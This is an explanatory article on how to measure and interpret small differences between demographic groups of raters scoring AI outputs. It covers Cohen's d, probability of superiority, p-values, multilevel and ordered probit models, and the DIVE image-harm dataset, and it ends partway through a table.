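# How to report and interpret small subgroup differences in human ratings of AI outputs

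## What a gap between groups of raters is and how it is measured

Developers of AI systems ask people to score outputs, such as chatbot answers or generated images, for harm, helpfulness or political slant. Researchers can then group the scores by the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, country or political party. The group averages are almost never identical, and they often differ by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. A gap that small may mean nothing, or it may matter a good deal, for instance if a safety filter tuned to the average judgement lets through material that one group finds threatening.

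A gap is a difference in how two groups of raters score the same items. Bias means that a model, a label or a measurement systematically favours or fails some group, and showing it requires more evidence than the gap alone.

### Who rates what

In a rating study, people called raters score items, which may be single outputs, conversations or images. Developers use the results to train models towards answers that people prefer, to check models for unsafe output, and to decide how a model should behave where people disagree. For example, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released data from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, who ranked four candidate answers to each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. OpenAI's earlier *Collective alignment* (2025) compared rankings from the same exercise with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models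 should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested.

A comparison of groups depends heavily on which raters score which items. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares several safety datasets. In DICES-990, 119 raters scored 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 52 raters per conversation. In DIVE, 636 raters scored about 1,000 generated images, with 32 raters per image. Because many people rate each item in these datasets, a researcher can compare women's and men's scores of the same conversation or image.

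In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom talked with several language models about topics of their own choosing. Participants rated the replies in their own conversations, so each conversation has a single rater. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. If older participants give higher scores in such data, they may be easier to please, or they may have raised subjects that the models handle well. Kirk and colleagues did find that some groups raised certain topics more often than other groups did, although every topic drew prompts from a mix of people.

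Recruitment also affects what a gap measures. Kirk and colleagues hired participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and sought UK and US samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The dataset as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. OpenAI also required its participants to read English and lists this among the sources of selection bias. In data of this kind, the Japanese raters are all people who read English, so a gap between them and American raters is not quite a gap between the two countries.

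### Ordered categories and equal distances

Many studies collect ratings with a Likert item, a question that raters answer by choosing one of a few ordered categories, such as five steps from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". The answers are ordinal data, which means the categories have an order but the distances between them are unknown. A 4 expresses more harm than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 and the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size. Interval data also have equal distances between neighbouring values. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, because the rise from 10 to 20 equals the rise from 20 to 30.

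Even on a slider with a hundred positions, which looks like an interval scale, one rater's 70 may be another's 85. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Taking the mean of Likert ratings treats the codes 1 to 5 as evenly spaced. Methodologists dispute this assumption, but many published gaps depend on it.

### Three ways to express the size of a gap

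Suppose that 40 people, 20 in each of two groups, rate one chatbot answer on a five-point harm item. The counts are invented:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20 raters) | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Group B (20 raters) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.3 |

The difference in means is 0.3 points. It is useful to have the difference in the units of the question, but whether 0.3 is a lot depends on how widely the ratings scatter. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation within the groups. The squared distances of the ratings from their own group's mean add up to 26.0 in group A and 24.2 in group B. Dividing the total, 50.2, by 38 (the 40 ratings less one for each group) gives a variance of 1.32. Its square root, 1.15, is the standard deviation, so d = 0.3 / 1.15 = 0.26, which means the group means are about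 a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen rater from group B gives a higher score than a randomly chosen rater from group A, with ties counted as half. Pairing every rater in group B with every rater in group A gives 400 pairs. The rater from group B gave the higher score in 182 of them and the lower score in 124, and the two tied in 94. The result is (182 + 47) / 400 = 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no tendency either way. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, favour the measure largely because people without statistical training can understand it. It also uses only the order of the categories rather than means, which suits ordinal data because order is all they have.

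If the ratings in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, either measure can be worked out from the other:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(probability of superiority)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ gives the z for a known share. The √2 appears because the probability concerns the difference between two random ratings, one from each group, and the standard deviation of that difference is √2 times that of a single rating. The chance that the difference is above zero is then Φ(d/√2), the form given in easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, a manual page for statistical software. For the invented table, Φ⁻¹(0.5725) is 0.183, and multiplying by √2 gives 0.26, the same d as before.

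Converting d to a probability of superiority makes small values easier to interpret. A d of 0.1 corresponds to 53%, a d of 0.2 to 56% and a d of 0.5 to 64%. For comparison, the easily visible difference in height between men and women in the United States has a d of about 2 and a probability of 92%, according to the figures that Ruscio and Gera cite.

Ratings in five categories can't be normally distributed, but the conversion works well for the invented table because its ratings are roughly symmetrical and the two spreads are nearly equal. Ruscio and Gera reanalysed a survey in which the ratings were not symmetrical and the spreads differed. In it, 516 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to accept a stranger's offer of sex. Men averaged 3.74 with a standard deviation of 2.16, and women averaged 1.37 with a standard deviation of 0.97. The probability of superiority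 was 0.82, which converts to a d of 1.29, but d is 1.42 when computed directly, assuming equal numbers of men and women. Harm ratings can cluster at one end of the scale in the same way when most outputs are harmless, so it is safer to compute both measures from the ratings than to derive one from the other.

### What the p-value adds, and what it mixes up

Another 20 people from each group would have produced different counts. The standard error of the difference in means is how much that difference would typically vary from one such sample to the next. Here it is 1.15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.36.

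*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance on the subject, defines a p-value as the probability, under a stated statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model usually includes the assumption that the true gap is zero. The observed gap of 0.3 is 0.83 standard errors from zero, and an ordinary t-test gives p = 0.41. If the two populations did not differ, samples of this size would show a gap of at least 0.3 in either direction about four times in ten. This does not mean that the true gap has a 41% chance of being zero, because the calculation already assumes that it is.

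A 95% confidence interval contains every gap size that the same test would not reject, meaning those with a p-value above 0.05. For the table it runs from −0.44 to 1.04, so group B might on average rate the answer nearly half a point lower than group A, or a full point higher. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers computed such intervals in many studies and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading it as the probability that a particular interval contains the truth. Such misreadings remain common. In a review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) describe a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false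 statements about an interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false.

Power is the chance, calculated before a study begins, that the study will detect a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Detecting a gap usually means obtaining a p-value below 0.05. If the true d is 0.26, a study with 20 raters in each group has a power of about 13%. Raising the power to 80% takes about 230 raters per group. The gap used in this calculation has to come from outside the study's own results, because power computed from the observed gap is only the p-value in another form, as Greenland and colleagues point out.

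Now multiply every count in the table by ten, and then by a hundred, leaving the proportions as they are.

| Raters per group | Difference in means | Cohen's d | Probability of superiority | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.57 | −0.44 to 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.23 to 0.37 | below 0.000001 |

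The groups disagree to the same extent in all three rows. The small rise in d comes from dividing by 38 rather than 40 in the smallest sample. With n raters in each group, the test statistic behind the p-value is d × √(n/2), so a small p-value can come from a large gap or a large sample, and readers can't tell which from the p-value alone. A d of 0.5 with 50 raters per group and a d of 0.05 with 5,000 per group both give a p-value of about 0.01. Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Many researchers still read significance as importance. In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues review, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a statistically significant result implies an important effect.

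A related mistake is to test each group separately and infer a gap because only one result is statistically significant. Suppose women prefer one model to another with p = 0.003, while the same comparison among men gives p = 0.13. Greenland and colleagues construct two trials with these p-values in which the observed difference is 3 points both times, but the standard error is 1 in one trial and 2 in the other. If the ratings followed this pattern, the observed difference would be the same for women and men, and the p-values would differ only because there were fewer men or their ratings varied more. To claim a gap, a researcher has to estimate the gap itself and put an interval around it. When many groups are tested at once, some p-values will be small by chance, and analysts have corrections for that.

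### Separating raters from items

In the invented table each person gave one rating. Real studies usually collect many from each: in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, every participant gave 16 ratings, one for each of four models in four domains. Some people are severe and others lenient, so ratings from one person resemble each other and carry less information than the same number of ratings from different people. Items differ too, because some outputs are plainly worse than others. A multilevel model gives each rater and each item its own deviation from the average:

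rating = average + group effect + rater deviation + item deviation + residual

In symbols, for rater i and item j,

Y_ij = μ + β·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here G_i is 0 for raters in group A and 1 for raters in group B. The average μ is the score a typical member of group A gives a typical item, and the group effect β is the gap between the groups. The rater deviation u_i is how far one person's scores sit above or below those of their own group. The item deviation v_j is how far one item's scores sit above or below those of other items, whoever rates it. The residual ε_ij is whatever remains. For example, if μ is 3.0 and β is 0.3, a lenient member of group B (u_i = −0.5) who rates a nasty item (v_j = 0.8) and reacts a little more strongly than usual (ε_ij = 0.4) gives it a 4.

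*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) uses an equation of this form for experts' scores of simulated counselling sessions between AI systems, with a deviation for each evaluator and each transcript. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) derive a similar model from measurement error theory. They divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. They also extend the model to subjective tasks, where two raters can give different answers and each be right from their own point of view. This affects how to interpret the residual, because if each rater scores each item only once, the residual combines lapses of attention with considered personal reactions to the item.

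Rater deviations can be large. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams that developed creative proposals with generative AI, estimated the variance between raters at 1.089, more than half of the total. The variance was 0.208 between teams, 0.084 between proposals and 0.629 for the residual. The study had only four raters, so the between-rater estimate is rough.

Variance shares of that size can change whether a gap is statistically significant. Suppose the 20 raters in each group all score the same ten items, and the gap is again 0.3. An analyst who treats the 200 ratings per group as if they came from 200 people will report a p-value of about 0.01. If half of the variance lies between raters, the correct standard error is 0.27 and the p-value is also about 0.27. Adding items would hardly help, because with only 20 raters per group the standard error would not fall below 0.26 even with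 thousands of items. Reducing it further would require more raters.

### Four places a gap can come from

A multilevel model estimates the group effect with a realistic margin of error, but it does not identify the cause. There are four possible explanations. The groups may really judge the outputs differently. They may judge them alike but use the scale differently, so that members of group B choose 4 for the same degree of harm that members of group A rate as 3. The study may have recruited unusual members of one group, or the groups may have chosen different things to rate, as can happen in PRISM. Or the gap may be due to chance.

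These look the same on a spreadsheet. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator as sources of trouble in labelled data, and argues that problems which look alike in the results can need different repairs. It also cautions that agreement does not prove a measurement valid, since raters can all misread a question in the same way. Two groups can also judge differently without showing a gap, because a difference in scale use can cancel out the difference in judgement.

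Chance is the easiest of the four to deal with, because adding raters narrows the interval, but it doesn't help with the other three. With 2,000 raters per group, the interval from 0.23 to 0.37 nearly rules out a gap of zero, but it would be the same if the gap arose only because group B ticks 4 more readily.

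## Rating categories treated as evenly spaced numbers

The 0.3-point gap in the invented table is a difference between means, so it depends on the assumption that the categories are evenly spaced. Raters may not use the scale that way. They might move from "not at all harmful" to the next category at the first doubt, but keep "completely harmful" for the worst thing they can imagine. In that case, comparing means can miss a real difference in judgement or show one that isn't there.

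In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the statistical power of typical experiments that evaluate computer-generated text. They concluded that the usual human rating study is too small to detect the modest differences between systems that researchers look for. To estimate power, they assumed a true difference and a realistic amount of noise, simulated many experiments, ran the planned test on each, and counted how often the result was significant. For ratings they used linear multilevel models, which treat the categories as evenly spaced numbers.

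Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, objected that this choice had also shaped the artificial data. Card and colleagues had in effect simulated interval data, but real raters produce ordinal data. Howcroft and Rieser therefore repeated the simulation with ordinal ratings, which required a model of how people choose a category.

### The ordered probit model

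The ordered probit model assumes that each rater has an unobserved, continuous judgement of the item, called the latent variable. The rater turns this judgement into a category by comparing it with a series of cut points. Five categories need four cut points. A judgement below the lowest becomes a 1, one between the lowest and the next becomes a 2, and so on. If the latent judgements in a group follow a normal distribution, the share of raters who choose a category equals the area under the curve between its two cut points.

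*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how to work backwards from the ratings to the cut points. In the invented table from the previous section, 2 of the 20 raters in group A (10%) chose category 1. In a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 10% of values lie below −1.28, so the lowest cut point is −1.28. Another five raters chose category 2, which brings the running total to 35% and puts the next cut point at −0.39. Doing the same for group B gives a second set of cut points.

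| | Category 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, share of raters | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% |
| Group A, implied cut point | −1.28 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| Group B, share of raters | 5% | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| Group B, implied cut point | −1.64 | −0.67 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Difference (before rounding) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Group B's implied cut points are all lower, and by similar amounts. The standard model assumes that both groups share one set of cut points, so it attributes the difference to the judgements: group B's whole distribution sits higher on the latent scale. (Groups may in fact place their cut points differently, which is a separate problem.) In symbols,

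P(rating = k) = Φ(τ_k − s) − Φ(τ_{k−1} − s)

where τ_k is the cut point above category k and s is the shift that applies to a particular rating. In a simple comparison s is 0 for group A and the latent gap for group B. In a multilevel version it also includes the deviations of the rater and the item. Software estimates the cut points and the gap together, by looking for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. For this table the latent gap comes out at about 0.28 standard deviations.

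Cohen's d for the same table was 0.26, so the ordinal analysis changed almost nothing. Group A's cut points are nearly evenly spaced, at 0.90, 0.77 and 0.90 apart, so taking means does little harm.

The latent scale has no natural unit. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), an automated evaluation method that predicts individual judges' ratings, discusses a related model as an alternative for ordinal scales. It notes that doubling a judge's means, standard deviations and cut points in that model would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the unit by convention, usually by setting one group's standard deviation to 1.

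### Fifty items or a hundred

Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordered probit models to six existing datasets to find realistic values for their simulation, namely the distances between cut points and how much raters and items vary. Raters had judged how typical chat replies, summaries and other machine-written texts were, how fluent texts rewritten for style or topic were, and how good restaurant descriptions were. One dataset repeated an earlier collection with clearer definitions and some training for raters, who agreed with each other more.

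Howcroft and Rieser's simulated experiments compared two text-generating systems. Each text received 3 or 10 ratings, and each system had 50, 100 or 500 items. The true difference between the systems was a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the distance between neighbouring cut points. Each simulated participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. Howcroft and Rieser ran 100 experiments for every combination, at low, average and high levels of variation between raters and items, and analysed each experiment with an ordinal and a linear multilevel model.

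The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference in every setting, and with 50 items it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the variation was high and the difference small, and nearly vanished in an extra run with extremely low variation. Small differences seem to be typical, since 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems in the real datasets were below 0.46 on the latent scale. A study with 100 items and three ratings each needs the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the variation is low.

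This strong result depends on how Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings. They used an ordered probit model, so one of the two models being compared was correct by construction. The simulation measures what the linear analysis loses if people really rate this way. The smallest true difference they list is a quarter of a category. Without a run in which the systems were equal, we can't tell how often each model would indicate a difference that doesn't exist.

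Comparing groups of raters is harder than comparing systems. When a study compares systems, the same person can rate texts from both, so much of that person's severity cancels out. It doesn't cancel between groups, because a rater in group A supplies no ratings for group B. The number of raters therefore matters more than the number of items, and an ordinal model is unlikely to halve the cost of a subgroup study.

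### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated several errors that come from using "metric" models, which treat categories as evenly spaced numbers. Lost power is the mildest. They found false alarms, in which the average ratings differ although the latent means are equal; misses, in which the latent means differ but the analysis does not detect it; and inversions, in which the group with the lower latent mean gets the higher average rating. Every article they surveyed in three psychology journals had used a metric model for its ordinal data. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the subject, gives the number of these articles as 68.

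A made-up example with two groups can produce all three errors. Suppose most outputs in a study are harmless, so that all the cut points lie above the average judgement, at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Group A's latent judgements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B is more divided, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the ratings that would result from three different latent means for group B.

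| | Latent mean | Latent SD | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 69% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 1.56 |
| Group B, false alarm | 0 | 1.5 | 63% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 9% | 1.87 |
| Group B, inversion | −0.3 | 1.5 | 70% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 1.67 |
| Group B, miss | −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 1.55 |

In the false alarm, both groups have the same latent mean, but their average ratings are 1.56 and 1.87. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.18, gives a d of 0.27. With 200 raters in each group, this gap has a p-value of about 0.008, and more raters would make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

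The groups' averages differ because the scale has no rating below 1. A more divided group has more people far above the average opinion and more far below it. Those far above give 4s and 5s, but those far below can only give a 1, the same rating as people just below the average, so the data don't show their stronger opinion. If the cut points had been symmetric around zero, the two halves would have cancelled out and both groups would have averaged exactly 3.

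In the inversion, group B on average judges the output less harmful than group A does by 0.3 on the latent scale, yet group B's mean rating is higher. In the miss, the groups differ on the latent scale by half of group A's standard deviation, but their mean ratings are practically identical.

Rank-based methods also give a false alarm. The probability of superiority, for instance, is 0.55 in favour of group B for these ratings, although it is exactly 0.5 on the latent scale. An ordered probit model that assumes equal spreads also finds a false difference, a latent gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. To avoid this, the model has to estimate a separate spread for each group. Group B's implied cut points, read off its ratings as before, are 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1.33. Each is two thirds of group A's value, which is the pattern that a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 0 would create.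 If group B had instead judged everything more harmful by the same amount, its implied cut points would all have been lower than group A's by that amount.

The two analyses can also rank items differently when the ratings are real. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post, fits an ordered probit model and an otherwise similar metric model to the star ratings of 30 films. The rank order of the films differs a good deal between the two models. One film is well ahead of another under the ordered probit model but behind it under the metric model. Nobody can observe the films' latent means to check which order is right, but the ordered probit model reproduced the actual distribution of stars much more closely.

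### The defence of means

Many methodologists think the danger is overstated. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, Norman (2010) responds to reviewers who rejected health researchers' t-tests. He points out that a t-test requires the means to be normally distributed, not the individual ratings, and that the central limit theorem makes means approximately normal with as few as five or ten people per group. He cites simulations by Boneau from 1960 with strongly non-normal data and groups of 5 and 15. In 17 of 20 cases, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 0.05 had an actual rate between 0.04 and 0.07.

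Norman does not see unequal spacing as a special threat. He reasons that it makes the relationship between the latent variable and the recorded number nonlinear, which changes the shape of the distribution, and t-tests are known to tolerate non-normal distributions. He also reports Gaito's argument that a test of whether two sets of numbers have different means is valid for those numbers, whatever they stand for. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes the related argument that researchers gain more from checking the statistical assumptions of an analysis than from consulting a list of what is permissible for ordinal data.

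Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, add that in simulations the F-test, which extends the t-test to several groups, is extremely robust. The exception they mention is unequal variances, which they say cause trouble only when extreme.

The false alarm can happen even if all of this is true. The average ratings in that example are 1.56 and 1.87, so a t-test correctly detects a difference, and its false positive rate is fine. The error comes afterwards, when someone concludes that group B judges the outputs more harmful on average. Norman concedes that, strictly speaking, we can't make inferences about the latent characteristic from the numbers, but he also promises that researchers can use parametric tests on Likert data, even with unequal variances, without fear of a wrong conclusion. That promise is too strong for conclusions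 about judgements. The spreads in the example are not extreme.

Carifio and Perla's defence is also narrower than people often assume. It concerns scales that add up at least eight related questions, whereas studies of AI outputs often ask one question about each output. Carifio and Perla say that a single Likert item should be analysed only very rarely. Liddell and Kruschke dispute the defence even for longer scales, because averaging several ordinal questions did not reduce the problem in their simulations.

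Still, the defenders are right in many cases. If two groups share the same cut points and the same spread, a higher latent mean lowers the share of ratings at or below every category. The group with the higher latent mean therefore has the higher average rating, however uneven the categories are, and inversions cannot occur. Comparing means also loses little power. For example, group A's ratings in the table are lopsided, with 69% in the lowest category. If each person gives one rating, comparing means would need about 5% more raters than the ordered probit model to have the same power to detect a small shift between group A and a second group with the same spread.

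That figure is hard to reconcile with Howcroft and Rieser's doubling. Their experiments were more complicated, with large variation between raters and items, and their two models calculated p-values in different ways, which may account for part of the difference. Norman's position looks stronger on power than their main result suggests. Unequal spreads, which their simulation did not examine, seem to be a bigger problem for it.

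The size of a gap is less reliable than its direction. Suppose group B's latent mean is 0.3 above group A's for every output, with equal spreads and the same cut points as before. On a mostly harmless output where group A's latent mean is 0, the average ratings differ by 0.27 points. On a borderline output where group A's latent mean is 1.25, in the middle of the cut points, they differ by 0.41 points. The latent difference is the same in both cases, but the gap in ratings is smaller for the harmless output because its ratings bunch at the bottom of the scale. An analyst might wrongly report that the groups disagree more about borderline material. Liddell and Kruschke also found false alarms of this kind, where one difference is compared with another. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated ratings near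 the ends of a scale and found bias in both the difference between groups and Cohen's d. In some cases, the biased estimate became more certain as the crowding got worse.

Whether the latent mean is the right target depends on the decision. In the false-alarm example, 9% of group B's ratings are in the top category, against 2% of group A's. That difference matters to a developer who wants to know how many people find an output completely harmful, and it would be misleading to report no gap because the latent means are equal. Group B is more divided than group A, and this shows mainly at the top of the scale.

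### When the distributions cross

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers debating means and ranks overlook the prior question of whether one group rates higher in any general sense. In their hypothetical example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | Mean |
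|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario I, Marines | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Scenario I, students | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Scenario II, Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
| Scenario II, students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

The students have the higher mean in both scenarios. In Scenario I, "students are sad more often" holds at every point of the scale. Among the Marines, 30% are never sad and 55% are rarely or never sad, compared with 20% and 40% of the students, and the Marines' cumulative share stays higher until both groups reach 100%. This is called stochastic dominance, which means that one group's cumulative share is at least as large as the other's at every category, so the other group tends towards higher ratings whichever cutoff is used.

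In Scenario II, 60% of the Marines and 36% of the students are sad sometimes or less, but the order reverses at the next category, with 70% of the Marines and 80% of the students sad often or less. More Marines than students are never sad, and more are always sad. Someone who used the means to decide where to send counsellors would still pick the students. Ranks lead to the same choice, because the probability of superiority is 0.63, with the students as the sadder group.

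Schnuerch and colleagues propose comparing four models of how two sets of ratings may be related. In the simplest, the distributions are identical. In the second, they differ by one constant shift of the cut points, as in the usual ordered probit model. In the third, the size of the shift can vary between cut points but its direction must stay the same, which is stochastic dominance. In the fourth, the direction can also vary, so the distributions may cross. The comparison uses Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicted the data than another.

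They found a real case of crossing distributions in a survey of more than 11,000 Americans in March 2020. Respondents rated how Donald Trump and their own state's officials were handling the pandemic. Trump received slightly more "excellent" ratings than state officials (24% against 21%) and many more "poor" ones (32% against 8%), and the model comparison strongly favored the unrestricted model. Party differences explained the crossing. Among Republicans, 47% rated Trump excellent, and among Democrats, 56% rated him poor, while views of state officials hardly differed between the parties. Within each party, the distributions no longer crossed. Crossing distributions can therefore indicate that a group contains two camps, which the group's average would conceal.

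An ordinary ordinal model does not solve this problem. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, a review of medical practice, warns that a treatment may help at some levels of an outcome and harm at others, and that a model with one constant effect can average these opposing effects to zero. Checking for dominance doesn't catch every case either. In the earlier table of groups A and B, the rating distributions cross in the inversion and in the miss, but not in the false alarm. In the false alarm, the latent distributions cross below the lowest cut point, so the ratings contain no information about the crossing.

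### What studies of AI ratings do

Researchers still assume even spacing more often than the methodological literature might suggest. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers with ordinal data from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 527 tests they could classify, 319 assumed evenly spaced data. Some of those researchers may have thought they had avoided the assumption by using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired ratings. But that test subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also known as the Mann-Whitney test, compares two separate groups and uses only the order of the ratings. Only ten analyses in the sample used ordinal regression models.

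Recent studies of AI systems show the same mixture. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compares mean ratings with paired t-tests. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), nine experts chose one of five categories to show how far they agreed with an automated score out of ten. The study converts the chosen category to a fixed number of points, adds these to the automated score, and treats the sum as the expert's own score. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) codes answers from −2 to 2 but compares the groups with Mann-Whitney tests, which give the same result under any coding that keeps the answers in the same order.

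Several studies treat ratings as ordinal but still use methods that assume equal spacing between categories. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) chooses rank tests because Likert data are ordinal, but applies them to ratings already averaged across raters. *RbtAct* (2026), which concerns AI-written feedback on research papers, reports means in its main results and adds medians, the share of ratings of 4 or more, and a score based on relative standing, all of which respect the order of the categories. However, its significance tests are signed-rank tests, which rank the sizes of differences between ratings, so the claim that the whole check avoids assuming equal intervals is slightly too strong.

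Changing the method often leaves the conclusions unchanged. *RbtAct* reaches the same findings with and without means. *HARPA* (2025), a system for generating research ideas, tested 11 rated qualities both by resampling the mean differences and with signed-rank tests. Both methods picked out feasibility and grounding, where the differences were 0.78 and 0.85 points. Agreement on differences that large is reassuring about those studies, but it is weak evidence that the methods would agree on a subgroup gap of 0.2 or 0.3 on a crowded scale. Both methods also subtract categories, so both assume that the categories are evenly spaced.

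Models that allow unequal spacing between rating categories are appearing mainly in work on AI judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other models. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) estimates the cut points between categories when it relates AI scores to human ones. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticize leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal scores as interval data. They propose a model that lets the steps between categories differ in size and estimates each judge's severity. The same model would suit human raters if it also included a group effect and a separate spread for each group.

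### Choosing the analysis

Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the ratings, because different ordinal methods can give very different results on the same data. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* compares two methods on data from medical trials. One assumes a constant effect across the categories, and the other, a chi-squared test, allows any pattern. For a trial called ANGEL-ASPECT, the p-values were 0.0035 and 0.000035. The paper also describes as invalid the common practice of first testing whether the effect is constant and then using that test to choose the main one. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main analysis in their plan and committing to report the full table of ratings for each group, whatever the result.

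A difference in means is enough when the claim is about the scores themselves. It is also enough to show the direction of a difference in underlying judgement if the groups have similar spreads, few ratings sit at either end of the scale, and the groups' cumulative shares do not cross. If ratings crowd at one end or one group is more divided, a claim about underlying judgement needs an ordinal model with a separate spread for each group. Any comparison of the size of gaps across items also needs this model. If the cumulative shares cross, or if a decision depends on a single category such as "completely harmful", the study should report the share of each group in every category and make no general claim that one group rates higher.

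## Harm ratings of AI images, and differences that are significant but tiny

A researcher with a suitable analysis still has to decide whether a gap is large enough to matter. A low p-value isn't enough to show this, because almost any gap becomes significant with enough ratings. DIVE, the collection of image ratings mentioned earlier, is a useful example because it is large and well designed for comparing groups, and it contains gaps of very different sizes, all with p-values below 0.01.

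*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups into 30 categories, such as Black women aged 18 to 27, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Every rater scored about 50 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. Removing careless raters left 31,980 responses from 637 people to 1,000 pairs. The 30 categories are nearly equal in size, and the people in each one together rated almost all the pairs, so a gap between women and men can't be due to the women being younger or seeing more harmful images.

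Raters judged how harmful they found each pair themselves and how harmful other people would find it. Both ratings used five categories from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", scored 0 to 4.

### Disputed images and willing raters

The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image models to produce harmful pictures. The participant who submitted a pair had called it unsafe, and five raters trained in safety policy then judged it, so each pair had between one and six "unsafe" votes. Rastogi and colleagues sorted the pairs by type of harm and topic, and took the most evenly split pairs first within each combination. Pairs with two to four unsafe votes make up 17% of the original collection and 53% of DIVE. The share of pairs that everyone had called unsafe fell from 44% to under 6%.

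The gaps in DIVE therefore apply to contested images. They probably overstate the gaps on ordinary output, most of which is so clearly harmless that groups have little to disagree about.

The raters were unusual too. They had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom (though the data list one as living in Mexico), speak fluent English, have some education beyond school and agree in advance to see harmful content. The people most upset by such images probably stayed away, and if one group has more of them, the study will understate that group's reaction.

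Removing careless raters could also have affected the gaps. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 raters, of whom the researchers excluded 70. Choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times was one of several automatic warning signs. Reviewers checked the flagged raters by hand, but sincere raters who saw little harm were more likely to be flagged. The public data mark the excluded raters, so anyone can repeat the comparisons with them included.

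### Gaps of 0.55, 0.57 and 0.503

The table gives the mean scores and the probability of superiority for the main comparisons. The values of d come from the conversion formula in the first section.

| | Harm to you: means | Probability | d | Harm to others: means | Probability | d |
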